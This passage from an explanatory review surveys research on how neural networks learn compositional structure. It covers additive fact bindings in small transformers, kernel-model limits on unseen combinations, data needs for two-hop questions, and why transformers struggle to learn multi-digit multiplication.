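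Another small model uses addition to find a fact in its prompt. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* describes a two-layer transformer without multilayer perceptrons that solved a synthetic version of tasks with prompts such as "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London." At each fact, the first layer writes an address, which is approximately the sum of an entity vector and a relation vector, and stores the answer separately. The second layer finds the address that matches the question and copies the answer. The sum accounts for 99.8% of the variance in the addresses, and patching the addresses makes the model give the answer from a different fact.

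The model can select the fact for one combination of person and relation even though its code for them is a sum, with no interaction term. Suppose that all the entity and relation vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The query for where Alice lives is u_Alice + v_lives. Its dot product with the address of the right fact is 2. For a fact about where Bob lives, or where Alice works, it is 1, and for where Bob works it is 0. Attention exponentiates these scores. If the head first multiplies them by 5, the right fact gets e⁵, or about 148, times as much weight as each fact that scores 1.

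Zhou's pretrained models, by contrast, had large interactions between person and relation, but Zhou measured the state at the end of the question, not the addresses of the facts. Such a code can also be easy to miss. In the two-layer model, sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting hidden states into interpretable features, did not recover the addresses as clean single features, although the model still worked perfectly with the states they reconstructed.

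### What similarity alone can teach

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, asked what a learner can conclude about an unseen combination if its representation of the inputs is fixed and it trains only a final linear read-out. The output of such a kernel model depends on how similar a new input x is to each training input x_i:

f(x) = Σ_i a_i K(x, x_i)

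K measures the similarity between two inputs, and training sets the weights a_i. The central condition is that K depends only on how many components the inputs share. If each input consists of a relation and an entity, K equals K_0 when two inputs share neither, K_1 when they share one and K_2 when they share both.

No training example shares both components with an unseen pair, so K_2 never comes in. This leaves

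f(r, e) = K_0 Σ_i a_i + (K_1 − K_0)(A_r + B_e)

where A_r is the sum of the weights for training examples with relation r, and B_e is the sum for those with entity e. The output is a constant plus a value for the relation plus a value for the entity. The model can memorise any interaction in its training data, but its interaction on unseen pairs is always zero.

Such a model can therefore generalise addition, but not multiplication, to new pairs of numbers. Lippl and Stachenfeld also show that it can learn an order (if A > B and B > C, then A > C) but not whether two items belong to the same group (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C). With two groups, "same group" is the negation of exclusive-or, which no threshold on a sum can compute.

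Even addition can go wrong, because the model stores part of each training answer under the exact pair, and this part is missing for new pairs. Suppose that the numbers run from −4 to 4 and have unknown labels, and that the training data contain every sum in which at least one number belongs to a set of p numbers with an average of zero. The model then multiplies every unseen sum by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

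where S measures how strongly the representation encodes each number on its own. It is 0.5 if the representation encodes nothing about pairs. With S = 0.4 and only sums that include 0 in the training data (p = 1), m is 0.67, so the model's answer for 3 + 4 is 4.7. With p = 4, it is 6.2.

When three kinds of image-recognition network had to add values assigned to pictures, they underestimated unseen sums in a similar way. They also relied on shortcuts in a task where a context determined which of two features gave the answer. When the context alone predicted two thirds of the training answers, all three did worse than chance on the new combinations.

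The theory strictly applies only to fixed representations, and Lippl and Stachenfeld didn't test language models. Transformers change their representations during training, and attention multiplies vectors that come from different tokens. These differences matter, since Kim and colleagues' successful models learned relations that addition can't represent.

### When the facts determine the answer

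A learner may also fail because its facts leave the answer open. In *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, September 2026), every entity has a position and every relation is a displacement. Learning a fact means making this error zero:

error = x_a + r − x_b

Take three places on a street grid. The bank is one block east of the station, the school is one block north of the bank, and the school is one block diagonally from the station. If we add the equations for the first two facts and subtract the third, all the positions cancel:

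r_east + r_north − r_diagonal = 0

The learner must now treat every diagonal step as one step east and one north, even in places where its training facts include no diagonals. But if the only diagonals in those facts are in another part of town, where the facts include no steps east or north, then no combination of the facts cancels the positions. The learner can satisfy every fact and still put the end of a new diagonal in the wrong place.

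The theory's central condition is that the facts determine the rule exactly when some weighted sum of their equations gives the rule's equation, provided that at least one solution obeys the rule. If the facts don't determine the rule, more training on the same facts cannot change that.

Rules that the facts do determine can still take a long time to learn. In the simplest network, the error in a rule after t passes through the data is a sum of terms that shrink at different speeds:

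error(t) = Σ_k c_k e^(−λ_k t/τ)

The c_k depend on the starting point, τ depends on the learning rate and the number of facts, and each λ_k depends on how strongly the facts constrain one combination of positions and displacements. Among 16 rules that the facts determined, the median learning time ranged from 4,000 to 21,438 passes. Rydel predicted these times from the data and the initial weights, usually to within one measurement.

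In another experiment, Rydel took networks whose facts left a rule open and added one fact that closed the gap. These are the shares of unseen combinations that the networks got right 2,000 passes later:

| Weight matrices in the network | With the added fact | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 11% |
| 2 | 100% | 3% |
| 3 | 100% | 3% |

A single fact could also connect two separate grids. Before learning this fact, the networks answered on average at most one of 80 questions across the grids. After 30,000 further passes, they answered about 78 to 80. Learning the link disrupted at least one earlier fact in 468 of the 600 networks, and all but one of those 468 recovered.

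Rydel's networks are linear, and they represent relations as displacements because the training objective requires it. The results distinguish a lack of evidence from slow learning, but only in a world where addition is the right rule. We don't know whether the predictions hold for transformers.

### How much data two hops need

*The Coverage Principle* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) examines how far a model can generalise by substitution alone. Suppose a model has learned that Washington is the capital of Mount Rainier's country and of the Grand Canyon's country. It can then treat the two parks as interchangeable in questions about their country. If it has also seen that the currency of Mount Rainier's country is the dollar, it can infer the same for the Grand Canyon's. A dataset's coverage is the set of questions that can be reached from its examples by such substitutions. The principle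 holds that a learner with no other way to generalise is reliable only within this set.

The researchers tested this on questions of the form

t = f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2), x_3)

where each x is one of n tokens. They filled the tables for f_1 and f_2 at random, so that no other regularity could help. With 50 tokens and 10,000 examples, every test question that combined familiar steps was within coverage, but one shared context was often too little evidence in practice. The more shared contexts supported a substitution, the sooner a GPT-2 model got the question right. Outside coverage, accuracy stayed at chance however long the model trained.

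The data needed for two hops grow at least quadratically with the number of tokens. Part of the reason is that there are n² pairs (x_1, x_2), and a model can't learn what a pair leads to without seeing it. If the learner needs k shared contexts before it treats two pairs as equivalent, the number of examples grows as n^c, ignoring logarithmic factors, with

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

The number of examples needed grows as a power of the number of tokens. The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and approaches 2.5 for large k. A revised version, *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025), proves that this many examples is also sufficient. The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens requires nearly five times as many examples. This exponent was the same for models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. For three hops, it was 2.58, but it fell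 to 1.76 when the models learned to write out the intermediate results.

Some questions use the same input twice, for instance when x_2 affects both steps. Two input pairs that lead to the same intermediate result are then interchangeable only if they also share x_2. As Chang and colleagues predicted, the models formed a separate state for each combination of intermediate result and x_2. They failed to generalise fully even when trained on nearly all the possible examples, and neither scaling to 1.5 billion parameters nor writing out the steps fixed this. After extremely long training, one model reached 96%, but it still did not form one shared state for each intermediate result. A researcher who looked for such a state and found none could wrongly conclude that the model takes no intermediate step.

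Random tables are the hardest case, and most real relations are more regular. Chang and colleagues name two further ways to generalise, both available in arithmetic: using a property that holds for all inputs, such as a + b = b + a, and using the same operation for several steps. The exponents also assume that every position draws on the same n tokens, while real facts involve far fewer relations than entities. The exponents are therefore a poor guide to how much text a model needs to learn geography.

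### Multiplying four-digit numbers

Ordinary training fails most strikingly on multiplication. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. A two-layer model trained on problems and answers got under 1% of new products right, although about 81% of its digits were correct. A 12-layer model did no better.

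The same two-layer architecture reached 100% with a method that Deng and colleagues had developed. At first, each training example included the written calculation, which for 12 × 34 is 48 + 360 and the running sum 408. After every pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the calculation, until only the problem and the answer remained. The model then had to produce each digit of the answer in a single forward pass, starting with the last digit.

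To see why the middle digits are hard, number the digits of both factors from the right, starting at 0. The total at position k is

t_k = (sum of all a_i b_j with i + j = k) + carry from position k − 1

The model writes the last digit of t_k and carries the rest. For 12 × 34, the totals are 2 × 4 = 8, 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, and 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408. With four-digit factors, the digit at position 3 depends on ten products of digits, and the digit at position 6 depends on all 16.

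With ordinary training, the model quickly learned the digits at positions 0, 1 and 7, and later the digit at position 2. It never learned the digits at positions 3 to 6, even though they were the only remaining source of error.

When Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a factor, the successful model's scores changed for every answer digit that depends on it. In the other model, the scores for the middle digits did not change with many of the factor digits they depend on. A linear probe also estimated t_k much more accurately from the successful model's states than from the other model's.

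The successful model divides the multiplication between its two layers. Each attention head in the first layer attends to one digit from each factor and stores information about the pair at an earlier position in the text. Heads in the second layer collect the pairs needed for the current digit. The model also represents the ten digits as points on circles like those in pretrained models. The researchers found no such pattern in the failed model.

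The stored pairs are additive. A head that puts a share α of its attention on one digit and the rest on the other gives

output = α A + (1 − α) B

where A and B are the vectors for the two digits. Bai and colleagues describe this as the way the heads realise partial products. Strictly speaking, the sum only identifies the two digits, and the perceptrons must still multiply them.

To test their diagnosis, the researchers trained a two-layer model without written steps, but also trained two of its attention heads to predict t_k. The model got 99% of the products right.

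### Data, training or size

Lack of capacity is the weakest explanation for the failure at multiplication, since the same small architecture can solve the task perfectly. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from writing numbers in a line. A model with 321 parameters can multiply if the products of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid and it applies a local rule repeatedly. But this design builds in much of the method for long multiplication, so its success doesn't show that multiplication should be easy for a transformer to learn.

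Whether the training data covered the task depends on what parts the model breaks a problem into. The 80,800 examples are about 0.1% of the 81 million possible problems, far too few for a model that learns each product separately. A model that multiplies digits has only 100 digit pairs to learn, and each pair occurs roughly 800 times at any two positions. The data therefore contains every digit pair, but the answers show only the combined effect of the digit products.

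The best explanation for the failure on multiplication is therefore an optimisation trap, in which the model learns the easy digits but training can't then reach the hard ones through small changes to its weights. But both remedies gave the model extra information about the intermediate results, so they don't show that a better optimiser alone would make ordinary training succeed. Kim and colleagues' experiment is less affected by this problem, because the models that succeeded were given the same facts as those that failed.

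Missing evidence better explains the failures on random two-hop questions and on Rydel's disconnected grids. In both cases, a larger network or longer training does not make up for the missing examples, but adding the right fact can make many answers available at once. The data a model needs still depend on how it learns, since the exponent is lower with written steps. Size can matter too, as in the analogy models with vectors of only 64 numbers, but none of these experiments suggests that factorisation fails mainly because networks are too small.

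### From small models to large ones

Training a small model can prove that a transformer can learn a certain structure, but not that pretrained models have learned it. Kim and colleagues leave open whether large models contain bilinear relations, and think it unlikely that one structure serves all of the models' knowledge. In ordinary text, people describe the same family in many ways and often state a fact in both directions. A pretrained model may therefore answer a reversed question correctly because the answer was in its training text, or fail because the names are rare.

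It is also hard to generalize from small models' failures to larger models. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters reached 95% on multiplication, far above their 12-layer model. We can't tell from this comparison whether the larger model did better because of its size, its earlier training or its data. A large model may also have learned to add and to multiply single digits before it sees a four-digit product, while the small models had to learn everything from the final answers.
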